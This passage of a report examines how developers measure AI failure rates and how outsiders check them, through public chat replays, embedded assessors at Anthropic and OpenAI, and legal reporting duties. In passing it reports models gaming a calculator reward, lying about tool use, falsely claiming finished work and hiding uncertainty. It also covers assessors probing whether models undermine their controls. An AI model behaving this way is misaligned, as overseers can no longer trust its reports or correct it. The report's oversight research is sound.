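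Complaints are much less useful for measuring how common a failure is. Users can't report a problem they don't notice, and the people who give feedback change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common during 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people were leaving ratings.

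Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which has more than 600 incidents, have similar limits. Developers can use them to learn about failures that others have already had. But the collections don't record how many times people used each system without a problem, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also depend on someone making each incident public, which a company may not do unless the law requires it.

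Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classified 19 of them, or 53%, as silent. In these cases, no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

The 53% is a poor estimate of how often monitoring misses failures in general. Bajaj took the incidents from court papers, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press, so severe cases are overrepresented. Failures that an alert catches within minutes rarely reach a court, which raises the silent share, but the collection also can't include failures that nobody has noticed, which lowers it.

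The share of silent incidents also depends on how Bajaj classified them. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation process itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labeled all the incidents. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure in a sample of 20, but that check didn't cover whether the failures were silent. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is very different from a chatbot.

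Bajaj argues that the result isn't just due to the choice of dramatic cases, because none of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent. That makes the labels more believable, but it doesn't correct for the fact that only some failures became public. The incidents show that serious failures can get past automatic monitoring, so developers need people to read and investigate complaints. A developer could get a more useful figure by recording how it discovered each of its own failures, including minor ones that never reach the press.

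## What outside assessors and regulators can check

Developers usually measure their own failure rates. They choose the conversations, instruct the grader and decide which results to publish, and they benefit if the public thinks their products are safe. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private. Many are about users' illnesses, marriages or suicidal thoughts, so publishing them all would be wrong.

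Outsiders can still test a model on conversations that people have agreed to make public. They can also work inside the company or compare its forecasts with what happened later. Regulators can legally require the company to provide information.

### Replaying public conversations

WildChat contains about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test whether outsiders could use these conversations instead of private data, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They then compared the failure rates with those OpenAI had measured in real use.

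The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private conversations. If the true rate were 10 failures per 100,000 turns, a typical WildChat estimate would be about 4 or 24, and a typical private one about 6 or 18. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

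In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The old conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use.

For six kinds of failure related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work, the average error with WildChat was about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the collection is also a poor test of constraints that weaken in long conversations. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also be less likely to mention suicide.

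Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. With five models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing whether the model had doubts.

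Real outsiders would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did, because OpenAI ran these tests with the live product's safeguards. A researcher who pays for direct access to a model may not get ChatGPT's system prompt and classifiers. Only OpenAI has checked WildChat against private data, so nobody outside the other companies knows how well WildChat predicts their models' failure rates.

Researchers can at least use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

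This agreement is surprising because ordinary chats and Petri's scenarios are very different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may capture a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common faults such as inventing facts may largely determine both rankings, in which case neither provides much evidence about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

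A public replay is therefore most useful for catching badly wrong claims. Suppose a developer claims 1 failure per 100,000 turns. If an outsider finds 100 failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations, the developer needs to explain the difference, but if the outsider finds 3, the claim could easily be true.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors work inside a developer's offices and can see information it doesn't publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent.

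In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

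The first reports under this arrangement appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

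The arrangement also produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check the private evidence, but they now know that people who saw it disagreed about what it meant.

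The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. In October, METR reviewers worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. The later team saw much more, so Anthropic had more to redact.

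OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Within the agreed access, it can set its own priorities.
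- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their full chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce accepts no payment apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace.

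Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public may never learn what it finds in the ones that OpenAI considers too risky or unfinished to release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, and can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal.

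Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

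These assessments also won't verify how often ChatGPT breaks a constraint in public use. OpenAI's first round concentrates on models during training and internal use, where an undetected problem could be most dangerous. Assessors could check a public failure rate with much less access. They would need to draw their own random sample from the logs, have people label it without seeing the developer's verdicts, and work out which traffic the logs leave out.

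They could also plant 100 known failures among the conversations that the developer's grader reads. If the grader catches all 100, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 3% of similar failures. The planted failures should include long conversations and several languages.

An assessment also becomes outdated when the model changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, recommends continuous assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with detailed reports at least every three months. But a product's default model can change twice in a summer, so assessors should recheck a failure rate after each major update.

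### Confidentiality and disclosure

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the company's safety information would help malicious users, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. The company said its redactions to METR's November report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, which attackers could use the day it was published.

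*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify. METR's experience supports this argument. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to combine it. Other researchers might have helped, but they can't see the redacted evidence.

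Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra's objection applies when those claims are vague. It is much less of a problem for claims about a failure rate, because the developer can state the event, unit, population, tolerated rate and confidence in one sentence.

Developers also have less reason to keep failure rates secret. Knowing that a model breaks its self-harm constraint once per 100,000 turns doesn't let competitors copy its training method. A developer that wants to hide its total traffic can publish the size of its sample instead. Rates for separate strata are more sensitive, because attackers could learn from them that refusals are weakest in a particular language. But the developer could give those rates to assessors first and publish them after fixing the weakness.

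### What developers must report by law

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. It includes monitoring models after release, which can involve collecting user feedback, and generally requires giving outside evaluators free access to the models.

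California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. These are the main reporting duties as of December 2026:

| Law or code | Status | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Serious incidents, including deaths | Without undue delay |
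| EU code of practice | Applies to developers that signed it | Serious incidents | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury; summaries normally every three months |
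| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act also has stricter monitoring rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Their developers will have to collect performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't classed as high-risk.

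None of these laws requires a developer to publish a failure rate with its denominator. They mostly require reports of individual incidents, which have the same weakness as public incident databases. If one company reports 4 deaths and another reports 40, the second may have a more dangerous model, ten times as many users, or a better system for detecting deaths.

The laws also leave out many constraint failures. If a chatbot gives suicide instructions and the user doesn't act on them, the developer usually has no serious incident to report. If the user dies, the developer may have to report the death under the EU rules, but only if it learns of it. SB 53 would probably not apply even then, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control.

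Another California law, SB 243, bears more directly on the duty to direct suicidal users to help. From July 2027, companies that operate companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number would be more useful if companies also had to estimate how many users expressed suicidal intent, because the same number of referrals could mean that a chatbot referred nearly all of those users or only half of them.

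The AI Office could ask developers for better evidence, such as a failure rate reported with the sampling method and grader errors. It can demand the information it needs to check compliance, appoint independent experts and test a model itself. But a developer that has never measured its failure rate would have to start collecting the data, so a standing requirement would work better than a request after a disaster.

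### Forecasts that outsiders can score

A developer can also let outsiders test its predictions without showing them any conversations. It publishes the failure rate it expects before release and the rate it measured afterward. It has to settle the list of failures, the grader's instructions and the scoring method in advance, so that it can't change them once it knows the result.

Williams and colleagues did much of this for GPT-5.4. They registered their hypotheses and scoring rules and reported results for all 20 kinds of failure. If they had published only the forecasts for violent wrongdoing and lying about tools, the method would have looked nearly perfect, and readers wouldn't have known how badly it did on calculator hacking.

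They also replaced their first forecasts after the release, and readers know this because they disclosed it. A developer could remove the need to trust such disclosures by giving its forecasts to an outside assessor before release. If it wants to keep the grader's instructions secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. The hash doesn't reveal the instructions, but anyone who later gets the file can check whether the developer has changed it since publishing the hash.

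A grader that makes the same mistakes before and after the release could still produce a good score. An embedded assessor could check for this by relabeling a sample from each period.

### Reading a published safety claim

Six questions are enough to find most of the weaknesses in a published failure rate or safety score:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What is the unit? | One failure per 100,000 turns and one per 100,000 users are very different rates |
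| Which population does it cover? | Hard test cases, simulated users and ordinary traffic give different results |
| How large was the sample, and who chose it? | A small or selected sample can miss rare failures |
| How often is the grader wrong? | False flags can outnumber real failures |
| What was the rate in the worst stratum? | An average can hide a small group at high risk |
| Did an earlier forecast match the outcome? | A developer with a record of good forecasts deserves more trust |

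OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking is a good test case because the outcome is now known. Its harassment forecast was equivalent to 46.6 failures per 100,000 replies, so the unit of measurement is one reply.

It is less obvious which traffic the forecast covers. If OpenAI drew the same kind of sample as Williams and colleagues' study, the forecast covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The same rate may not apply to GPT-5.4 when people use it through another company's product.

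The measured rate after release was 63.4 per 100,000. If the forecast and the measurement each came from 200,000 replies, chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 15 per 100,000. The actual difference was 16.8, so the forecast was probably too low, though not by much.

The grader could have a larger effect on the rate itself. If it wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 5,000, about 20 of the 63.4 measured failures are false. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI validated its graders, but that the graders may be imperfect. A reader would need the false-flag rate to know how many of the 63.4 were real.

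The forecast is a single average, so it doesn't show the rate in the worst stratum. Suppose 1% of replies were in a language where harassment was ten times as common as elsewhere. If the rate in every other language was 46.6 per 100,000, the overall rate would rise only to about 51.

On the last question, the forecast predicted that the harassment rate would fall from GPT-5.2's measured 56.0 per 100,000, but it rose. Assuming no change would have been more accurate.

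Even so, this forecast is more useful than the self-harm score of 0.934 on the GPT-5.6 card, because it is about ordinary use and could turn out to be wrong.
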